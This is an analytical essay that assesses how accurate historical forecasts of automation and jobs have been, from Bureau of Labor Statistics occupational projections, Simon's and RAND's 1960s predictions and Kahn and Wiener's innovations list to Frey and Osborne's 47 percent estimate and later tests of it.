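| Occupation group | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 | 1990 | 1995 |
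|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 0.0% | +3.2% | −4.4% | −0.9% | −5.6% |
| Managers | +4.6% | +0.3% | −17.2% | +4.4% | −9.9% |
| Professional* | −5.9% | −0.1% | −3.0% | −14.4% | −11.3% |
| Sales | −5.4%† | +6.4% | −5.1% | −21.8% | −7.4% |
| Clerical | −5.4%† | −3.8% | −6.8% | +6.0% | −8.3% |
| Farming, forestry, fishing | +26.3% | +11.8% | −5.4% | −6.0% | −3.6% |
| Craft | +3.4% | +2.2% | −4.8% | +16.3%‡ | +6.2% |
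| Operators and labourers | +3.6% | +7.2% | +1.2% | +16.3%‡ | −1.7% |
| Service | +3.1% | +7.4% | +6.7% | +0.9% | −6.6% |

*Includes technicians until 1980. †Sales and clerical combined. ‡Craft, operators and labourers combined.

The Bureau predicted the direction of change correctly for every group in these five sets. Rosenthal calls this "no major feat", because every group except farming grew each time. The groups are also broad enough to hide mistakes. In the set that Carey and Kasunic examined, the Bureau expected operatives to increase and labourers to decrease slightly, but the reverse happened.

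For individual occupations, the average error was 20.8 percent for 1975, 22.4 percent for 1980, 21.1 percent for 1990 and 24.0 percent for 1995. Employment moved in the predicted direction in 84 percent of occupations for 1975, and in 78, 81 and 72 percent for the three later years. Rosenthal concludes that accuracy did not improve, although the Bureau had gained better surveys, more historical data and more elaborate models.

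The four averages are not strictly comparable, because the evaluation for 1995 covered 348 occupations and the one for 1975 only 76, and small occupations are harder to predict. But accuracy also did not improve among occupations with roughly half a million or more workers, where the average errors were 11.2, 10.1, 14.5 and 12.2 percent.

Many of the errors had little to do with machines. The Bureau expected the number of college teachers to fall in the 1980s because there would be fewer people aged 18 to 24, but colleges enrolled more older students and a larger share of the young. Such errors could still mislead people about technology. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, write that some analysts in the early 1980s relied partly on the Bureau's projections when they predicted that technological change, among other causes, would shift employment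 towards low-skilled jobs. Jobs in the professions grew by 37 percent in the ten years to 1990, about twice as fast as the Bureau had projected.

### Simple trends and rapid change

Straight-line trends predicted 1980 employment about as well as the Bureau did. Carey and Kasunic extended each occupation's 1960s employment trend to 1980 and found that the result was closer than the official projection in 46 of 64 occupations. But some of the trends missed very badly, and the average error, weighted by occupation size, was 15.1 percent for the trends and 14.1 percent for the Bureau. The Bureau's 1975 projections had a clearer advantage over trends, with an average error of 20.8 percent against 26.2 percent, but those trends were based on only six years of data.

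In a second test, Carey and Kasunic recalculated the 1980 figures as if the mix of occupations within each industry had stayed as it was in 1970, which removed step 5's forecast of how new machines and methods would change the mix. The average error rose only from 22.4 to 22.9 percent, and the projections for half the occupations became more accurate. The Bureau's judgments about changing work had improved some projections, such as the one for elementary school teachers, and made about as many others worse.

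Stekler and Thomas reached a similar conclusion about the labour force projections for 2000. The projected total was only 0.2 million too high, whereas keeping participation rates at their 1988 level would have given an error of 6.1 million. But the projection was so close partly because the Census Bureau had underestimated the population. With the true population, the projected participation rates would have given an error of 3.8 million, compared with 1.9 million for the 1988 rates.

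The Bureau's projections were least accurate for occupations where employment changed fastest. The average error was 30.1 percent for occupations that grew by more than half in the 1970s, against 9.4 percent for those that grew more slowly. Of the 18 occupations that shrank, the Bureau failed to project a decline in 12 and underestimated it in the other 6. Rosenthal (1992), in *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment*, found that the Bureau was similarly cautious in the next decade's projections, forecasting average growth for too many occupations.

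Any imperfect forecast would show part of this pattern. The occupations that grew fastest will include many that grew unexpectedly, so a forecaster will usually have underestimated them. Errors expressed as percentages of final employment also exaggerate missed declines, because that number is small. But chance does not explain why the Bureau predicted so few declines. For 1995 it expected only 39 occupations to shrink, and 80 others that it had expected to grow also shrank. Rosenthal suspected that the Bureau was reluctant to project losses. The Bureau correctly expected computers to reduce the need for typists, but Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri report in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* that the fall was larger than projected. The Bureau's economists later changed their procedures, and for 2006 they expected 125 occupations to decline.

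## Forecasts in the 1960s of what machines would be able to do

The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked mostly at machines that companies had already begun to install. The first researchers in artificial intelligence made bolder forecasts, about machines that did not yet exist. Herbert Simon, the best known of them, also predicted how such machines would affect jobs. He worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and later won the Nobel prize in economics.

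### Four feats within ten years

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet lecture, written with his colleague Allen Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), forecast that four things would happen within ten years.

Until then, computers had mainly solved well-structured problems, which have a known procedure for finding the answer. Simon and Newell had helped to write a program that proved theorems in logic using heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps so that the computer need not try every possibility. They expected heuristics to let computers solve the less structured problems that managers and scientists face. More broadly, they expected that in "a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied"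 (quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

| Forecast for November 1967 | When it came true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 | Right but late |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 for the proof alone, the 2020s for both | Right but late |
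| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | The 1990s, on a generous reading | Right but late |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Has not happened | Too high |

Of these forecasts, the one about chess has the firmest date. According to AGIRecord, a website that lists failed AI forecasts, the strongest programs of 1968 played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and relied much less than Simon and Newell had expected on rules of thumb for choosing which moves to consider.

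The theorem forecast came closest to being met by the deadline. In 1966 a program helped to prove an unproved lemma in lattice theory, but a mathematician guided it and the result was minor. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since the 1930s. However, people had posed that problem, and AI systems did not begin to find important results as well as prove them until the 2020s.

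The forecast about music is harder to judge because critics disagree. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but this does not show that they considered it great music. In psychology, many researchers came to describe the mind as a processor of information, which is much weaker than what Simon and Newell forecast.

Some people doubted the chess forecast at once. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who recalled reading about the program behind it and laughing, "because I knew too much about chess". This is an exception to what Wise found, which was that expertise in a field did not make people better at predicting its future. But it is only an anecdote, and the writer misremembers the lecture as being in 1956.

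### "Any work a man can do"

Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing "any work a man can do". Writers have dated it to 1956, 1960 and 1965. It appears in Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, so AGIRecord gives the deadline as 1985. But much of that book reprints work from 1960, and the sentence appears to belong to the older part. If so, the deadline was 1980. Simon certainly held the view by 1960, because he wrote in another essay that year that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years". Writers who give the date as 1956 probably confused it with the year of his first reasoning program.

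The forecast overestimated what machines would be able to do by any of these dates. By 1985 computers could work out the parts needed for a customer's order and guide a welding robot along a car body, but no machine could tidy an unfamiliar room or hold an ordinary conversation. More than forty years later, machines still cannot do every kind of human work.

### Why Simon did not expect mass unemployment

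In the same writings, Simon predicted that people would still have jobs. He expected them to keep jobs that required adapting to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and jobs in personal service, where people deal with each other face to face. He was confident that personal service would employ a larger share of the population by 1985.

He based his reasoning on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do the task for which it gives up the least of everything else. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 60 reports or cook 20 meals, and a person can write 3 reports or cook 10 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 3 reports for each meal it cooks, while a person gives up only 0.3 of a report.

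Suppose there are 100 hours of machine time and 100 hours of human time, and customers want 1,000 meals. If the machines do everything, they spend 50 hours cooking and the other 50 writing 3,000 reports. If people do the cooking, the machines can write 6,000 reports. Employers therefore gain by hiring people, even though the machines are twice as fast at cooking and twenty times as fast at writing.

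Comparative advantage keeps people employed only while machine time is scarce, and it does not guarantee that they can live on their wages. If a person cooks half as many meals an hour as a machine, an employer will pay that person at most half the machine's hourly cost. The person can earn up to $30 an hour if the machine costs $60, but only $2 if it costs $4. The horses in the 1966 fable also had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed. Machines that can do every job therefore need not cause mass unemployment, but whether they do depends on how many there are, what they cost and how low wages can go.

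Simon's employment forecast was right. The number of Americans in work rose from 66 million in 1960 to 107 million in 1985, and private services' share of payroll jobs grew from about one in seven to more than one in five. Unemployment rose from 5.5 percent to 7.2 percent, which was far from mass unemployment. But this outcome is weak evidence for Simon's reasoning, because he had argued that people would keep their jobs even if machines could do everything, and machines could not do everything.

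Simon was much too optimistic about incomes. Akst recounts that Simon expected the average American family to have $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after the turn of the century. The economist Robert Heilbroner scoffed at this in a review. He calculated that the 3 percent annual growth Simon assumed would raise the figure to $56,000 by 2025 and $224,000 within a century, and he thought people would stop wanting more goods long before that. Simon answered that the economic problems of his generation and the next would be "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance".

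The average family income in 2000 was about $66,000, or roughly $12,400 in 1966 prices, less than half what Simon had forecast. He had not foreseen the slowdown in productivity growth after 1973. Heilbroner's objection also proved wrong, since families at that income showed no sign of running out of things to buy.

### The RAND panel

Simon and Newell were enthusiasts forecasting their own field. The RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that worked largely for the US military, tried to get a more balanced view by questioning many experts at once. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the results. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. This was meant to stop a famous name or a persuasive speaker from swaying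 the group. The study was a forerunner of later expert surveys, such as the one that AI researchers answered in 2016.

About 150 people received invitations, and 82 took part in six panels on subjects from automation to war. They included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and 5 writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were among them. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants.

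There were four rounds, about two months apart. In the first, the experts proposed developments they thought might occur. In the second, they gave the probability that each development would happen in various periods. From these answers, the researchers worked out the year when each expert thought the chance reached 50 percent. They reported the median year and the range covering the middle half of the answers. In the last two rounds, experts who disagreed with the majority could give their reasons, and everyone could revise their dates.

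One item shows how the group reached agreement. It originally predicted that computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and some experts answered "never". The researchers reworded it to describe a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. The median answer became 1995, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2025. After the researchers explained that the machine need only respond correctly to printed questions, the median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984–2000. The question had become easier, so the experts had not necessarily changed their minds about computers.

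The automation panel's membership also changed between rounds. Its members returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth, and only about one participant in seven answered all four. The median forecast could therefore have shifted partly because different people were answering, not only because participants changed their minds.

The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of median date, so a range of years means that an item's median date falls between the known dates of the nearest items before and after it.

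| Automation item | Median date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 | Computers tracked most airliners by the mid-1970s, but not every small aircraft | Nearly right |
| Shops check credit and record sales through a direct link to banks | 1974–1979 | Common from the 1980s | Right but late |
| Automation of offices and services displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Employment in both grew | Too high |
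| Computers look up legal information | 1974–1979 | The Lexis service opened in 1973 | Right |
| Computers translate with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Reached for general texts in the late 2010s | Right but late |
| Robots widely collect refuse, do housework and inspect sewers | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners sold widely from 2002; people still collect most refuse | Too high |
| A machine scores above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | No machine could handle a whole test of this kind until the 2020s | At least 30 years too early |
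| Households print newspapers sent by facsimile | 1990–2010 | People read the news on screens instead | Too high |
| A link between brain and computer extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | Experimental implants let paralysed people move a cursor | Too high |
| International agreements use the gains from automation to guarantee everyone a basic living | 2024 | No such agreement exists | Too high |

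The panel's forecasts were most accurate for storing, finding and sending information, and least accurate for tasks that require a machine to understand language or move around in an untidy world. Translation had seemed close because computers could already store a dictionary. In 1977 a Canadian system began to translate weather bulletins well, but the bulletins have a small vocabulary and use the same phrases every day. General translation took about forty years longer than the panel expected.

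Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels, including the one on automation, for the date by which they were 90 percent sure an event would have happened. This date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent date. For an event expected in 1979, fifteen years ahead, the 90 percent date would be 1991. Good general translation arrived a quarter of a century after even that date, so the experts were overconfident as well as too early.

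In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a retrospective for RAND, Bauman (2020) counts automatic translation among the predictions that came true, along with artificial organs and robots that have eliminated some jobs. This is correct if the predicted dates are ignored. But the original study was meant to help governments plan, and a government that had stopped training translators in 1975 would still have needed them.

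The forecast about office work failed for a different reason. The panel combined the capability, its adoption and its effect on jobs in a single item, and although computers did take over a great deal of filing, calculating and typing, the rest of the forecast was wrong. Almost all the respondents considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought that countermeasures would prevent the worst. They rated new kinds of employment and retraining most highly, and thought cutting the working week by 20 percent would be less effective. One respondent objected that "there is no relation between level of technology and level of employment". That expert was closer to the truth about the following fifteen years than the panel was, but a median does not show such dissenting views.

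Gordon and Helmer conceded that their emphasis on medians could hide a minority that turned out to be right, and that they had worded many questions ambiguously. A later check on another Delphi study suggests that the RAND panel's optimism was not unusual. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) went back to the contributors to a 1969 forecast and found that their predictions had been too optimistic and that many had become disillusioned with the exercise.

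### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, contained the decade's best-known list of forecasts. It named a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. According to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, a biographer of Kahn called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology.

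Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred forecasts is a better test than most collections of old predictions, because they fixed the list in advance and gave every item the same deadline. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technologists and futurists to rate each item on a five-point scale. They judged fewer than half of the forecasts both good and timely. Kahn and Wiener had called all hundred "very likely", so they were also overconfident.

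Albright sorted the innovations into nine groups and found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while fewer than half were correct in every other group. Kahn and Wiener expected businesses everywhere to keep their records on computers, and households to have computers that communicated with the outside world. They also expected artificial moons to light up large areas at night.

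The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because some of it could be luck. If the nine groups were equal in size, each had about eleven forecasts, and 80 percent would mean nine correct. If every forecast, whatever its field, had a 45 percent chance of success, a particular group would get at least nine right about 1.5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the nine groups would do so is about one in eight.

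Albright's explanation is that computing had steady trends. More powerful chips made more complex uses possible, and cheaper chips let more people experiment, some of whom found further improvements. Forecasters could see the trend at the time. Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, pointed out in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The doubling later slowed to about every two years but continued past the end of the century.

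But other fields also had steady trends in 1967. The cruising speed of airliners rose from about 100 miles an hour in the 1920s to almost 600 by 1960, and has hardly changed since. The British economist John Kay argues that someone who extrapolated from past progress in 1966 would have expected far too much of materials, transport and medicines, and too little only of electronics. If Kay is right, computing advanced faster than its old trend, and Kahn and Wiener could not have known from the trends alone which field would keep advancing, which makes Albright's explanation easier to apply in hindsight than in advance.

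Relying on computing trends has also produced very poor forecasts. Luu graded the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on exponential progress in technology, and found only 7 percent of them accurate. Luu blames this partly on Kurzweil's habit of assuming that a new technology will solve many problems at once. Forecasters can use the trend in chip prices to predict when a pocket-sized computer will be affordable, but not whether people will want to use it as they imagine.

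Trends in computer speed could have helped forecasters estimate when a machine would become chess champion. Programmers later found that a chess program gains roughly 50 to 70 rating points each time its computer doubles in speed. The best program of 1967 had a rating of about 1,500, and Kasparov's in 1997 was about 2,800. Closing that gap takes between 19 and 26 doublings. If speed doubles every eighteen months, that means 28 to 39 years, so a computer would reach Kasparov's level between 1995 and 2006. Simon and Newell could not have made this calculation in 1957, because nobody had yet measured how much faster computers improved play, but a careful forecaster could have made a rough version of it by the early 1980s.

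Forecasters could not make a comparable calculation for translation. The methods that finally worked needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1964, so translation also depended on falling computing costs. But nobody could say how much power would be enough until researchers had discovered those methods.

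## Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk

The RAND panel had asked experts to guess when machines would gain particular abilities. Half a century later, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, asked experts about 70 occupations and used a statistical model to extend the answers to almost the whole American workforce. Their paper *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

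Frey and Osborne wrote while unemployment was still high after the financial crisis, and began from Keynes's definition of technological unemployment. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted more than 4,100 citations of Frey and Osborne's paper by August 2019 and listed researchers who had applied its scores to Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Australia and 40 developing countries.

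### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Since the early 2000s, economists had mostly assumed that computers take over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and leave the rest to people. Frey and Osborne thought this was out of date because programs could now learn from large amounts of data to do things that nobody could write rules for, such as reading handwriting. They argued that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any task that didn't involve one of three "bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (such as finding and handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

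Their method had five steps:

1. They met a group of machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford and read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought the best current equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose the occupations about which they felt most confident, and labelled 37 of them as automatable.
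2. They picked nine O\*NET ratings to stand for the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
3. They trained a classifier, a program that estimates the probability of a label, on the 70 labels and the nine ratings.
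4. They used it to score all 702 occupations that had the necessary data, which covered 97 percent of American jobs.
5. They called an occupation high risk if its score was at least 0.7, and added up all the jobs in those occupations.

The classifier gives each occupation a number, f, with similar numbers for occupations that have similar ratings. It then converts f into a probability with the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so an f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 2 gives 0.88 and an f of −2 gives 0.12. An occupation that resembles several of those labelled automatable gets a high probability, and one that resembles none of the 70 labelled occupations stays near 0.5.

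Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher 89.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. This shows that the experts had labelled occupations consistently, but not that their labels were right. If they had underestimated how hard it was to automate the work of both accountants and loan officers, the classifier would have reproduced the mistake and the test would have counted it as correct.

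The classifier could also override the experts' labels, because Frey and Osborne assumed that some of them were wrong. The experts had labelled waiters not automatable, but the classifier gave them 0.94, so more than two million waiters and waitresses count towards the 47 percent. Surveyors had been labelled automatable but got 0.38. In all, nine of the 70 occupations ended up on the opposite side of the cut-off from their label. Some other scores are hard to explain. Barbers got 0.80 and hairdressers 0.11, while tour guides got 0.91 and travel guides 0.06.

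### "Perhaps a decade or two"

Frey and Osborne judged what machines could do. They wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they did not estimate how many new jobs might appear or forecast total employment.

Frey and Osborne did not keep to this throughout. They wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that these occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They also treated the scores as a rough timeline. They expected a first wave in which computers would probably replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff, and factory workers. Progress would then slow until engineers overcame the bottlenecks.

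The method does not support a timeline. A high score means an occupation resembles those the experts called automatable, and the experts were not asked for dates. Frey and Osborne inferred the slowdown from the shortage of occupations with middling scores. Coelli and Borland point out that this type of formula, when trained on labels split almost evenly between 0 and 1, tends to push scores towards those extremes anyway.

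Many readers took the number as a forecast of job losses. Even Michael Handel, writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022, took it to mean that the United States would have 47 percent fewer jobs after two decades. That is a much stronger claim than that 47 percent of jobs were at risk, because it implies that nobody who lost a job would find a new kind of work.

The 47 percent estimate cannot be checked for accuracy as worded because it does not specify an outcome or a deadline. Researchers can still test whether the occupations rated as high-risk later shrank, and whether the three bottlenecks continued to limit automation.

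### How the number depends on the choices behind it

Frey and Osborne gave no reason for setting the cut-off for high risk at 0.7. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk using other cut-offs, and did the same with two simpler statistical models trained on the same 70 labels. They counted only employees, which may be why they got 48.2 percent rather than 47 at the original cut-off.

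| Cut-off | Original scores | Linear model | Non-linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

The original scores could therefore have produced a headline figure of 64 percent or 31 percent. A cut-off also treats an occupation with a score of 0.71 as wholly at risk and one with 0.69 as safe. If the scores were true probabilities, one could multiply the number of jobs in each occupation by its score and add up the results instead of using a cut-off. The figures above imply that the total would be more than half of all jobs.

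The cut-off matters a great deal, but it is not what makes the estimate large. Its size probably comes from the labels. The experts called 53 percent of their 70 occupations automatable, and a classifier trained on such a sample tends to put about half of all occupations on each side. Frey and Osborne picked the 70 because they felt sure of them, without trying to make them representative of American jobs.

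Coelli and Borland found some of the labels doubtful. The experts called accountants and auditors fully automatable, but the tasks O\*NET lists for that occupation include interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and designing record-keeping systems. The experts were also asked to judge occupations on the assumption that the necessary data existed, although collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Of the 13 managerial, professional and technical occupations labelled automatable, 12 were rated average or above for getting information. Coelli and Borland also suspect, without direct evidence about the Oxford group, that people who build a technology tend to expect too much of it. The optimism of Simon and Newell fits this pattern.

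Occupations that need more manual skill, the first bottleneck, tended to get higher risk scores. If machines struggle with such work, the scores should be lower. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average rating for manual dexterity was 22 in low-risk occupations, 34 in medium-risk and 36 in high-risk. This is probably because jobs that need skilled hands usually need less negotiation and originality, which the classifier weighted more heavily. But a real bottleneck should be enough by itself to prevent automation. A robot that cannot keep its footing on a sloping roof cannot replace a roofer, however little persuading roofers do, yet roofers got a score of 0.90.

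### The rival estimate of 9 percent

The best-known alternative came from the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who objected that people with the same job title often do different work. One bookkeeper may spend all day entering figures while another also deals with customers. According to Coelli and Borland, the three economists used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks, estimated how those tasks were related to the 2013 scores, and used the result to give each worker an individual score. They concluded that only 9 percent of American jobs were at risk.

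Coelli and Borland dispute that the gap between 47 and 9 percent measures how much work varies within occupations. The survey sorted American workers into only 39 broad groups and asked about a limited set of tasks, so it could not distinguish well between occupations in the same group. Suppose that a group contains two occupations of equal size, with scores of 0.95 and 0.35. If the occupations are scored separately, half of the workers are above 0.7. If the survey data are too coarse to separate them, the best estimate for every worker is 0.65, and the share above 0.7 falls to zero even though the work is the same.

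Most of the original scores lie near 0 or 1, so averaging mainly moves them towards the middle and leaves fewer workers above a high cut-off. It can also raise the count. If a group contains scores of 0.95 and 0.55 that average 0.75, everyone in it is above the 0.7 cut-off. Averaging seems a sound explanation for the gap as far as it goes, but it does not show how much of the gap would remain if the survey were more detailed.

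The 9 percent figure is also not independent of the 47 percent estimate, because Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to the 2013 scores, which came from the same 70 labels. If the experts were wrong about accountants, the error would affect both estimates, as well as the national estimates that applied the American scores to another country's mix of jobs.

### Employment in high-risk occupations up to 2018

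Coelli and Borland also compared the scores with employment growth in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment in the high-risk occupations, those with scores above 0.7, grew by about 7.4 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The full range of scores predicted growth better than this two-way split. Average growth was about 13 percent for occupations with a score near 0 and 6 percent for those with a score near 1, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking was therefore somewhat informative, although the high-risk occupations as a group did not shrink.

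The scores added nothing to the older distinction between routine and non-routine work, which Frey and Osborne had called inadequate. Employment in routine office and sales work grew by about 1 percent, while other kinds of work grew by 11 or 12 percent. When Coelli and Borland compared occupations within the same broad type, the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1 fell from 6.6 percentage points to 2.7, too small to distinguish from zero. The scores had seemed to predict employment mainly because they overlapped with the older categories. Under the scores, 81 percent of jobs in routine office and sales work were at high risk, compared with 12 percent of managerial, professional and technical jobs.

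The number of personal care aides, who help old and disabled people at home, rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018, even though the occupation had a risk score of 0.74.

Five years is a short test of a forecast for "a decade or two". Frey and Osborne were thinking of technologies that few employers had bought yet, so unsurprisingly, older kinds of automation explained more of the early changes. Still, a government or student planning in 2013 for the next five years would have done at least as well by asking whether a job was routine as by using the scores.

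Handel's study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics covered 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had named as vulnerable. For most of them, he compared the Bureau's projections for 2008 to 2018 with actual employment. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent, close to the projected 7.8 percent and slightly faster than the 6.6 percent growth in all American jobs. The projections for individual occupations were much less accurate. The table shows some of these projections beside the 2013 scores.

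| Occupation | 2013 score | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Tax preparers | 0.99 | +2.9% | −9.7% |
| Loan officers | 0.98 | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | +3.5% | +2.8% |
| Paralegals | 0.94 | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 0.92–0.96 | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Labourers and freight movers | 0.85 | −0.8% | +27.5% |
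| Reservation and ticket agents | 0.61 | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Reporters and news analysts | 0.07–0.11 | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Surgeons | 0.004 | +17.0% | −30.0% |

Telemarketers were at the top of the 2013 ranking, and half of their jobs disappeared in ten years. The Bureau had projected a loss of only 11 percent, another example of its reluctance to forecast steep declines. But its economists attribute most of the fall to do-not-call registries and caller ID, so the score may have been right about the decline for the wrong reason.

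The Bureau missed the decline of programmers by almost as much, and attributes it mostly to companies moving the work abroad. Job titles matter here too, because the number of people developing software applications rose from 515,000 to 944,000 over the same ten years, and computer occupations as a whole grew by 31 percent. The loss of programmers' jobs therefore did not mean that less programming was being done. Handel thinks robots probably did not cause the fall in the number of surgeons.

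A working machine does not necessarily reduce employment quickly. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that was said to make about 350 hamburgers an hour and pay for itself within a year. Some writers concluded that robots might eliminate a quarter to a half of fast-food jobs by about 2030. By 2018 fast-food employment had grown by almost 30 percent, more than twice as fast as the Bureau had projected. Robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale since 2002, but the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 percent between 2008 and 2018.

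Handel also examined how unusual a fall of 47 percent in twenty years would be. Between 1999 and 2018, 81 occupations lost more than 45 percent of their jobs for any reason, including trade. Those losses totaled 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999, and other occupations gained far more. The 47 percent was much too high as a prediction of the fall in total employment by about 2030. Frey and Osborne did not make that prediction, but this evidence also counts against their remark that computers would replace high-risk occupations "relatively soon".

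### Do exposure scores predict unemployment?

Employment figures can hide people who lose their jobs, because an employer may dismiss workers who cannot use a new machine and hire the same number who can. For *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) therefore collected monthly records from every US state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020. They used these records to calculate how likely workers in each broad group of occupations were to be receiving unemployment benefits.

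They then tested the 2013 scores alongside other exposure scores and related measures, such as the share of workers with a degree. The Frey and Osborne score alone explained 0.1 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, states and months. The best single score, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7 percent. The scores also disagreed about which occupations were exposed, though they are supposed to describe the same thing. On average, one score explained only about 11 percent of the variation in another.

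All the scores combined explained 29.1 percent of the variation. A model with only education, skills, state and time of year explained 57.9 percent, and adding the scores raised this to 76.2 percent. Frank and colleagues conclude that the scores capture different aspects of exposure and that technology has a substantial influence on unemployment. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is less secure because a dozen measures together can distinguish one group of occupations from another quite well. Builders may be out of work more often than nurses for reasons unrelated to computers, and the scores could improve the model's fit by distinguishing the two groups.

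The 2013 scores had one modest success in this study, as required skills changed more in the occupations rated more automatable. This fits an effect that Frey and Osborne deliberately left out, in which a machine takes over some of a job's tasks and the worker does others.

### Employment from 2019 to 2024

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared the scores with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024, a period that includes the first years of ChatGPT. Their working paper, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, was published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in July 2026. They started from the 40 occupations in which Microsoft's chatbot Copilot seemed most useful and the 40 in which it seemed least useful, and matched 70 of these with a 2013 score. The averages below are theirs, and the medians come from their list of occupations.

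| Risk group in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in jobs | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 |

The low-risk group was the only one that grew, which at first sight makes this the best result so far for the 2013 scores. Total US employment rose by about 5 percent in the same period, so the other two groups did worse than the country as a whole. But the moderate-risk occupations shrank more than the high-risk ones, and small occupations distort the averages because each occupation counts equally, however few people work in it. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131 percent, and without them the high-risk average would be about −6 percent, the same as the moderate-risk average. Half of the low-risk occupations lost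 jobs, and that group's average depends heavily on a 55 percent rise among prosthodontists, a very small dental specialty.

The 70 occupations are also a tenth of the original 702, and they were chosen for their usefulness to a chatbot. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period. Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused the changes, and their data are too limited to show whether the ranking has become more accurate since 2018.

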